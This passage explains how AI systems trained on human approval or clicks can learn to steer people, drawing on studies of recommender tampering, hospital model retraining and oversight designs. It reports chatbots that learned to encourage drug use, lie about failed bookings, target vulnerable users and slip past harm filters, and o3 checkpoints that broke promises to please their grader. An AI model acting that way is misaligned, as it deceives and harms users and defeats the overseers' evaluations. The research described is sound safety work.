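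The same process distorts the checks a hospital would use to decide whether to retrain a model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that when treatment prevents an outcome the model predicted, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, this distortion grows as the model helps patients more.

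A harmful model can pass the same checks. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly regardless of treatment, and doctors therefore withhold a demanding treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly, so the prediction looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when a model can cause harm this way and still distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before. It also finds that a decline in this ability can indicate that the model is helping patients.

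Retraining a model automatically whenever its measured accuracy drops is risky, because the drop may come from patients the model helped to save. *High Time for Pathology AI*, recent guidance for laboratories, recommends investigating the cause first and treating retraining as one option among several. It also advises laboratories to record who approved each new version and keep a plan for returning to the old one.

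## When a system is rewarded for steering people

If a developer rewards a system whenever someone accepts its output, outputs that make people readier to accept receive more reward than equally good ones that don't, and training makes them more common. By contrast, when a hospital retrains its scan tool on clinicians' decisions, the next version may inherit the old one's influence on those decisions, but the process doesn't favour versions with more influence.

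### Drift and steering

Drift is a change in people that a system causes as a by-product. If a video site shows someone cooking videos because they click on them, their interest in cooking may grow, as in the simulations described earlier. But the site would show the same videos even if interests never changed. Steering happens when training reinforces an output because of its effect on how the person responds.

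Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, turn a similar distinction into a test. The test compares the policy that training produced with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system exploits what Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, where they can switch off the effect, but not with real people.

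A system may be able to learn tampering even if no system has done so. Learning it requires a causal path from a recommendation, through the person's opinions, to later clicks, and some change of opinion that would raise the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that nearly all leading recommenders based on reinforcement learning have such a path. Designers can't easily close it by hiding people's past behaviour from the system, because the system needs those records to predict what people will click on next.

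A system can learn to steer people without intending to, and without any concept of a person who can be influenced. The policy gradient formula described earlier multiplies each update by the reward that followed the action, regardless of how the action earned it. Suppose 12% of cheerful replies get a thumbs-up, compared with 10% of blunt ones. Training then makes cheerful replies more common, whether they contain better answers or only put people in a better mood.

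The test by Kasirzadeh and Evans covers changes in people that increase the system's reward later. Flattery can earn a reward immediately, by winning a thumbs-up for the reply that contains it, even if the person is otherwise unchanged. That is also steering, because the reward comes from the flattery rather than the quality of the answer.

### How the incentive grows over time

A developer who trains a system over many interactions usually adds up the rewards, often giving less weight to later ones:

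total = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the first interaction, *r*₂ is the reward for the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the system myopic. If γ is 0.99, a reward 30 steps later counts 74% as much as an immediate one.

An example with invented figures and no discounting shows the effect. A left-leaning reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article irritates the reader and raises the chance of a click on later left-wing articles by four percentage points. If a news site makes five recommendations, showing only left-wing articles gets 2 clicks on average, while starting with one right-wing article gets 1.86. If it makes 30 recommendations, left-wing articles alone get 12 clicks, while eight right-wing articles followed by 22 left-wing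 ones get about 16.6, so the site gets more clicks by irritating the reader first.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can move from one to the other but not back. If the system can eventually get more reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. This is because the reward lost by influencing the person is a fixed amount, while the gain keeps accumulating.

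A longer horizon can also discourage bad influence. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the site less, and a system that optimizes only for immediate reward doesn't account for that later loss. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored training over longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

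### Myopic systems that influence people anyway

Setting γ to 0 should at least stop a system from giving up clicks now to change people in ways that bring more clicks later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this can fail too. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score higher by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. Such changes aren't always bad, since a collision alarm also changes its own data when it prompts drivers to brake.

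Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. To test what reveals a hidden incentive, they built a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 points and raises its next reward by 1 point. A learner trained only on the immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, and simple learning methods almost never did.

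The result changed when the researchers trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. These populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still trained only on its immediate reward. Learners that had cooperated earlier were collecting the benefit, so they scored well and got copied. Q-learning, a standard method, also settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any copying. An agent that repeats its moves tends to be cooperating when it receives the reward for having cooperated before, so Q-learning can credit that reward to the current move instead of the earlier one.

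In a simulated news service, the same copying of successful learners improved predictions but also shifted users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built such shifts into the simulation, so their finding is only that copying increased them. The increase appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%. Rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news service.

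Companies do something like this copying when they test several versions of a product on users and keep the one with the most engagement. Even if each version trained only on immediate clicks, a version that makes its users click more by the fourth week has an advantage in a month-long test.

### Simulated readers and shifting tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning system would find a strategy like the one in the news example. Their simulated site made 30 recommendations to each reader from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Readers who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%.

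The learned policy had three phases for readers on either side. During roughly the first quarter, it recommended articles that revealed which way the reader leaned. Next, it mostly recommended the opposing side, even though this got few clicks. In the second half, it switched to the reader's own side and collected the extra clicks. Centrist readers, whose preferences the system could not shift, got centrist articles. The policy used the same strategy on types of reader it had not been trained on.

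This strategy earned little more than a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The small difference also suggests that a company might give up little by avoiding tampering, at least in this environment.

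The simulation's weak point is its rule that opposing articles polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on previous research, but in Levy's Facebook experiment, described earlier, news from the other side made people slightly less hostile to the opposing party. If that is the usual effect, this strategy wouldn't work on real readers. The simulation still shows that a standard learning method can find and use a polarising effect where one exists, without being programmed to account for readers' opinions.

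In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how far a recommender moved people's tastes and whether the people would have wanted the result. Simulated users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers scored the chosen items by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

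| Preferences used to score the items | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best on users' current preferences, the only ones an engagement measure captures. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they consumed had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. The recommender in the last column was also rewarded in training for items that would have appealed to users under the other two sets of preferences, which somewhat reduced engagement.

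Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they note that not every real setting is like that. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### Which influence is illegitimate?

People's preferences change anyway, and often for the better. A good teacher changes what students enjoy, and someone may open a therapy app to learn to think differently. A rule against all influence would forbid these changes too, so a developer who wants to prevent manipulation has to decide which of a person's preferences should count.

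Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he would rate it at +100. A system rewarded for the sum of his ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him. Bob ends up satisfied with a change he would have objected to beforehand. The same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it, so the mathematics alone can't distinguish Bob's case from a change most people would approve of.

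They compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Five show the range:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
| Those the person starts with | The system holds people to views they may have good reason to abandon |
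| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help people improve on that path |
| All those the person could come to have | Often the only policy acceptable to all of them is to do nothing |

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change those preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

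Ordinary training of chatbots on human feedback resembles the second row of the table, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective will solve this problem in general, but they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory. The problem is greatest for politics and taste, and matters less in cases that almost anyone would condemn, such as a chatbot encouraging a recovering addict to use drugs.

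### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) produced that behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that already had ordinary safety training, to get approval from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds and opening situations, and other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from the users' point of view.

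Each round began with conversations between the current chatbot and these users. The researchers took the conversations with the best and worst ratings, labelled them thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and updated the chatbot with KTO, the method for single labels described earlier. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. The conversations covered four kinds of task:

- **Therapy talk:** the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes replies that support it.
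- **Booking help:** the user asks for a reservation, but the booking system returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tend to dislike hearing about errors.
- **Advice on an action:** the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, and has a good experience if they go ahead.
- **Political questions:** the user reveals an opinion and likes agreement.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds on every task and then became more extreme. The trained chatbot told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before an important evening was a great idea. It claimed to have booked a restaurant table when the booking had failed. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medication that prevents organ rejection. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

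Composer raised its reward by exploiting gaps in how Cursor counted events, but this chatbot exploited weaknesses in the people who judged it. In the booking task, users don't have to be unusually vulnerable to be misled, because anyone who can't see the error message might give a thumbs-up for a booking that failed. A real customer would discover the failure at the restaurant, after the thumbs-up had been added to the training data.

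### Targeting the vulnerable

Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and approved of sound advice.

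Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Two almost identical conversations could get opposite answers if the description of the user's character differed. Any consistent difference in background would be enough of a cue, even without an explicit statement that the user was gullible.

If a chatbot can tell users apart, the majority's feedback doesn't override a small minority's. Suppose 98 of 100 users reward sound advice and two reward encouragement, with one point each. The chatbot would earn 98 points by giving everyone sound advice and two by giving everyone encouragement, but 100 by giving each user what they reward. Feedback from the 98 helps keep their own advice sound, but it contains no information about how to treat the other two.

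A chatbot that learns from paid raters usually knows nothing about the person who will judge a reply, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to individuals. An assistant that remembers its users has the information needed to tailor them.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

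The tests missed much of the problem even without the safety examples. Training on approval often left the chatbot's scores unchanged, including when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Standard test questions lack the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including a five-point harm scale and one that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations. The chatbot then learned a subtler tactic that earned a similar reward. It talked people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

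In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. Its training data contained only borderline cases that the filter had classified as harmless. It seems to have learned from those cases what kind of behavior earned approval, and then produced more extreme versions of it than any in its training data.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. The written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot arrives at its reply, as they acknowledge, so it is poor evidence of intent.

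The researchers simulated the users and decided in advance which of them would approve of what, so the experiment can't show how many real people would thank a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. They admit that the advice task is unrealistic, because its users always enjoy the harmful action. The training also lacked the other rewards that companies combine with users' approval. The experiment does show that if a small and recognisable group gives this kind of feedback, a chatbot trained on approval can learn to identify that group, and common tests can miss this.

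### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The flattering update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was mentioned earlier and shows what can happen when a company adds users' approval to other rewards. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

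OpenAI launched the update despite some expert testers' doubts because it had done well in A/B tests, which compare versions on live users. It had also done well in the standard evaluations. The testers were mainly concerned about tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

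OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including the thumbs-up reward, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people tire of flattery, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But if flattery makes people more dependent on the chatbot or more certain of their own views, they may be satisfied for months, and rewarding long-term satisfaction would then strengthen the incentive to steer them.

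### Do people prefer flattery?

One large set of experiments suggests that they do, by a modest margin. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 chatbots affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided they were. The chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

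Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to be sycophantic about as often as commercial products are, or not to be sycophantic.

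After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other group, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger. Neither making the reply sound less human nor telling people that it came from an AI reduced them.

The same people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, found a 9% difference in rated quality in both the live conversations and the imagined conflicts. Even a difference this small can affect training if it is consistent. A reward model trained on such ratings would score affirming replies slightly higher on average, and reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot towards them in millions of conversations.

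These are ratings from a single session, and people who say they would return may not do so. Many users also dislike flattery when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' comments about ChatGPT and found that many people considered the compliments at the start of replies irritating and inefficient. People who write about flattery have already noticed it, so they may not be typical. The finding is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who studied support for people's side of a conflict. Such support is harder to recognise as flattery than praise for a clever question.

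People can also approve of an answer because it has misled them. Williams and colleagues describe 2024 research by Wen and others on whether models trained with human feedback learn to convince people that wrong answers are right. This could happen even if nobody enjoys flattery, because when an error is hard to find, a more convincing wrong answer gets a better rating than a less convincing one.

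### Weeks of use

Researchers have to follow people over more than one conversation to see whether they come to depend on a flattering chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one study, a representative sample of Americans repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with an AI over three weeks. The sycophantic version consistently made people feel good in the moment, but it did not produce the later benefits that support from other people usually brings, such as feeling more connected to friends and family. It also changed how participants approached their close relationships.

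By contrast, a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found no significant effect from the version of the chatbot experience people were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use rather than the other way round.

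A company that rewards a chatbot for bringing people back would reward dependence as well as usefulness, because both produce return visits. These studies suggest that sycophancy can feel good for weeks without helping, so a person's satisfaction over that time is weak evidence that a chatbot is good for them. The studies don't show that any company has trained a chatbot to make people dependent.

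### What users' complaints are good for

Dropping user approval as a source of feedback would remove useful information. OpenAI calls its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "often useful" and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback was also one of the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw its update within days.

In the experiment with vulnerable users, feedback from the other 98% also worked, since the chatbot kept giving those users sound advice. The problem is treating approval as the opposite of a complaint. A complaint usually points to something the person has noticed, but approval can mean that nothing went wrong, that the person hasn't yet discovered the failed booking, or that they enjoyed hearing they were right. Complaints can also mislead, because users may complain about an honest answer they didn't like, as the simulated customers did when the chatbot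 mentioned an error.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

In all these cases, training could reinforce steering without the model representing anyone's approval, but some newer models do reason about who or what scores them. The Apollo Research and OpenAI study *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

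This is hard to measure because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's aims whenever the grader and developer agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which the two disagreed. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve the claim or recognise the test.

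They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
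|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had become more sensitive to the grader, not simply more dishonest. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier version did.

A broader set of 14 coding evaluations gave similar results. The invented documents in these evaluations concerned harmless style choices, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop the grader prefers. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions of the model had merely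 become better at absorbing documents.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained in reward hacking.

These results come from unfinished versions of o3, so they don't show how the released model behaves, and the grader was not a person who clicks "accept". Højmark and colleagues note that reward-seeking can depend on context, and that a model might follow simple rules about what satisfies users in ordinary chat while reasoning explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Nobody has shown that training on users' approvals makes a model treat the user as its grader. If it did, the change would not show up in the acceptance rate, because the model would earn approval by doing good work wherever users could tell good work from bad.

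## What can weaken the loop

Most proposed remedies change one link in the loop: how the person decides, what the developer records, what the system shows, or what training rewards. This can leave the other links unchanged. For example, showing items at random gives neglected items another chance but doesn't stop people from accepting recommendations out of habit. A developer could also stop training on whether people accept recommendations, but this would discard useful complaints along with misleading approval, and people would still defer to the machine.

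### Answering before the machine does

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. In one version, people give their own answer before they see the machine's. This should help if people defer because they anchor on the first answer they see.

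In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people in the United Kingdom attempted two puzzles that tend to provoke a quick wrong answer. People without help got 33% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. A third group could answer alone before consulting ChatGPT. Their initial answers were 38% correct and their final answers 67%, so most of the gain came after they turned to ChatGPT. They also consulted it about twice as often as the people who had it from the start. ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so the study shows that answering first can make people use good advice more, but not that it helps them resist bad advice.

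Answering before seeing the AI's opinion did not measurably help doctors in one study. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group, so reducing its influence may simply have made the physicians less accurate.

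A physician's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A developer can avoid this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has produced its own.

Having clinicians answer first may help the loop mainly by leaving a record. A hospital that stores both answers has an unassisted label for every scan and can see how often clinicians switch. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) recommends keeping initial judgements and the order in which people saw other answers, because otherwise independent agreement looks the same as conformity. The drawback is that clinicians have to read every scan in full, which takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save. They may also enter a careless first answer if they know they can see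 the machine's with one click.

### Asking for reasons

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a different kind of forcing on 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory. About half of the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

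Writing down reasons cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%, which raised the catch rate from 35% to 59%. Acceptance of sound suggestions went from 81% to 86%, which was not a statistically significant change, so there was no sign of a higher false override rate. In the simple model of the scan tool, rates like these would raise long-run accuracy from about 65% to 81%, but rejecting a writing suggestion doesn't supply a correct one in its place.

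Students had to give a reason for both accepting and rejecting recommendations, so neither response was easier. In the emissions task described earlier, only rejection required extra work, and people rejected less. This difference matters for any form that asks clinicians to explain overrides but not acceptances.

The reasons were often thin. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" or repeated the AI's claims about benefits. Ten of the 64 students who had to write reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. The main drawback was the extra time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time spent deciding rose from about two minutes to five. Half the suggestions were flawed and the exercise took place once, so it is unclear whether people would still write thoughtful reasons after several hundred mostly sound suggestions.

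Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The methods did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

Users also tend to dislike these designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier research in which the methods that most reduced overreliance often struck people as frustrating or cumbersome. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) found that prompts to think improved people's writing and their instructions to the AI, but people felt the prompts added effort and made the tool less helpful. A company that chooses designs by how much users like them would probably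 drop the ones that make users' acceptance of recommendations more informative.

### Showing the case for both options

People who see arguments for only one answer may never consider the other. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult two-option questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it.

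Reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. When a model is right three times in four, a good argument for the other answer usually supports the wrong one. Balanced arguments may therefore be most useful where the model is often wrong, or where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any method of oversight with deferring to the model, which is often hard to beat.

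### Revealing choices an agent made unasked

An agent often makes decisions that its user never thought to specify. In an example from *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes all the pupils live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher checks the price against the website, finds no error, and has to pay a surcharge on arrival.

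Interrupting the teacher about every such assumption would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The researchers instead propose letting the agent finish and then showing what would have happened if it had chosen differently. They tested this on 48 people with some training in statistics, who saw analyses of two datasets. For one dataset, each person saw a single analysis, picked because it gave the highest or lowest result of nine defensible ones. For the other, they saw three or all nine. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result with

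weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (result shown − initial estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the result and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

Seeing alternative analyses lowered the weight people gave to an extreme result by 0.28. It also added about 138 seconds of reviewing time, and people rated the task as more complex. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further improvement. Few participants came up with alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis.

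The study probably overstates the everyday benefit, because an agent's single answer is not usually the most extreme one available. People also prepared the alternatives in advance in the study. An agent that chose which alternatives to show could still steer its user by leaving out the awkward ones.

Another approach is to list an agent's decisions while it works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, built a side panel called Sidecar that does this. They had 16 employees of a large technology company do one task with it and one without. Six of them discovered unwanted decisions before the agent had finished, so they could step in. But the median rating of mental demand was 5 out of 7 with Sidecar, compared with 2.5 without it. One designer had deliberately left choices of algorithm to the agent and did not want to hear about them. She would rather have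 seen choices about spacing and fonts.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) goes further with a system that asks programmers about design decisions and turns each answer into tests of the agent's code. A study of 14 programmers found that this kept them and the agent in agreement about the design. The tests are also useful in a learning loop because they record what the programmer wanted separately from whether the programmer later clicked "accept".

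### Asking less often about what matters more

If people stop reading prompts because most are trivial, removing the trivial ones should make the rest more noticeable. Experienced users seem to want this. Of the 21 surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred a coding agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce approval prompts. A user can approve a whole plan instead of each step, but the agent may then do something the plan didn't make clear. An "always allow" rule saves the most effort but gradually widens what the agent may do without asking. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is safe only if it is configured correctly. Screening by risk, in which software decides which actions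 need a person's approval, could provide both fewer prompts and good security, but as of May 2026 the paper found no product using it. Claude Code's automatic check, the default since August, has a similar aim.

Screening has a cost of its own, because nobody reviews the harmful actions that the screen misses. It helps only when

share of harmful actions the screen flags × catch rate on flagged actions > catch rate when people review everything.

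The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A screen that flagged 90% of harmful commands for review would improve on that rate if people caught just over 15% of the ones it flagged. But if careful reviewers already caught 95% without the screen, using it would lower their rate, because they could catch at most the 90% it flagged.

Fewer prompts also change the acceptance signal. Once people are no longer asked about routine commands, they will reject a larger share of the remaining requests, even if the agent is as good as before. A developer who compared acceptance rates before and after the change would wrongly conclude that the agent had become worse.

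Asking more questions at the start can backfire. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered a chatbot's clarifying questions spent 23% less time reviewing its response than people who had not, and the reduction was similar for sound and flawed responses. People may have assumed that a chatbot that had asked about their requirements would also meet them.

### Judging a random sample without the recommendation

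None of these designs guarantees an independent answer, so a developer also needs some data that the system did not influence. The most direct way to get it is to hide the recommendation on a random sample of cases. The scan tool would still mark each of these scans, but the clinician would diagnose the scan without seeing the mark. The share of marks that match the clinicians' diagnoses is an estimate of the tool's accuracy.

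The sample has to be random. If clinicians chose which scans to read blind, they might pick the easy ones, and if the hospital used only cases where someone had objected, it would miss the errors everyone had accepted.

The sample of blind diagnoses also has to be large. If the tool is right on 80% of scans and the blind diagnoses are perfect, the standard error of an accuracy estimate from *n* scans is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). To find out whether accuracy has changed, the hospital has to compare two estimates, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large.

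| Blind scans per round | Standard error of one estimate | Standard error of the change between two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 8.0 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 13,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

When clinicians in the earlier example caught only 5% of errors, the tool's accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the first round of retraining. A hospital checking 2,000 blind scans per round would usually miss this, and would need about 13,000 for an 80% chance of detecting it. By the fifth round, accuracy had fallen by six points in total, and about 770 scans per round would give the same chance of detection. A hospital with a small sample can still discover the problem, but only after several worse versions have gone into use.

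Blind diagnoses can also be wrong. Suppose clinicians working alone are right on 85% of scans, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. A tool that is right on 80% of scans will then agree with them on only 71%, because 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. If the tool's accuracy falls by 1.4 points, the agreement rate falls by only about 1 point, so the hospital needs an even larger sample to detect the change. If the clinicians and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, the agreement rate can overstate the tool's accuracy. That could easily happen when the tool learned from those clinicians, or when they have come to diagnose as it does after months of use. Having several clinicians read each scan would help, though experts don't always agree either, as Baltay and colleagues' radiology panel showed.

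The hospital can use blind diagnoses for training as well as for measurement. In the same example, repeated retraining lowered the tool's accuracy towards 62.5%. If a random 10% of the labels came from blind diagnoses that were 85% accurate, accuracy would instead settle at about 75.6%. This assumes, as before, that each new model is exactly as accurate as its labels. A modest amount of independent data can limit this decline, but it can't make up for reviewers who miss nearly every error in the other 90%.

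### Waiting for outcomes

A biopsy result or a later scan can correct mistakes that the clinician and the tool share. But outcomes arrive slowly. If a hospital waits two years to see whether a tumour appears, it may have replaced the tool several times by then, so the results may apply to a version it no longer uses.

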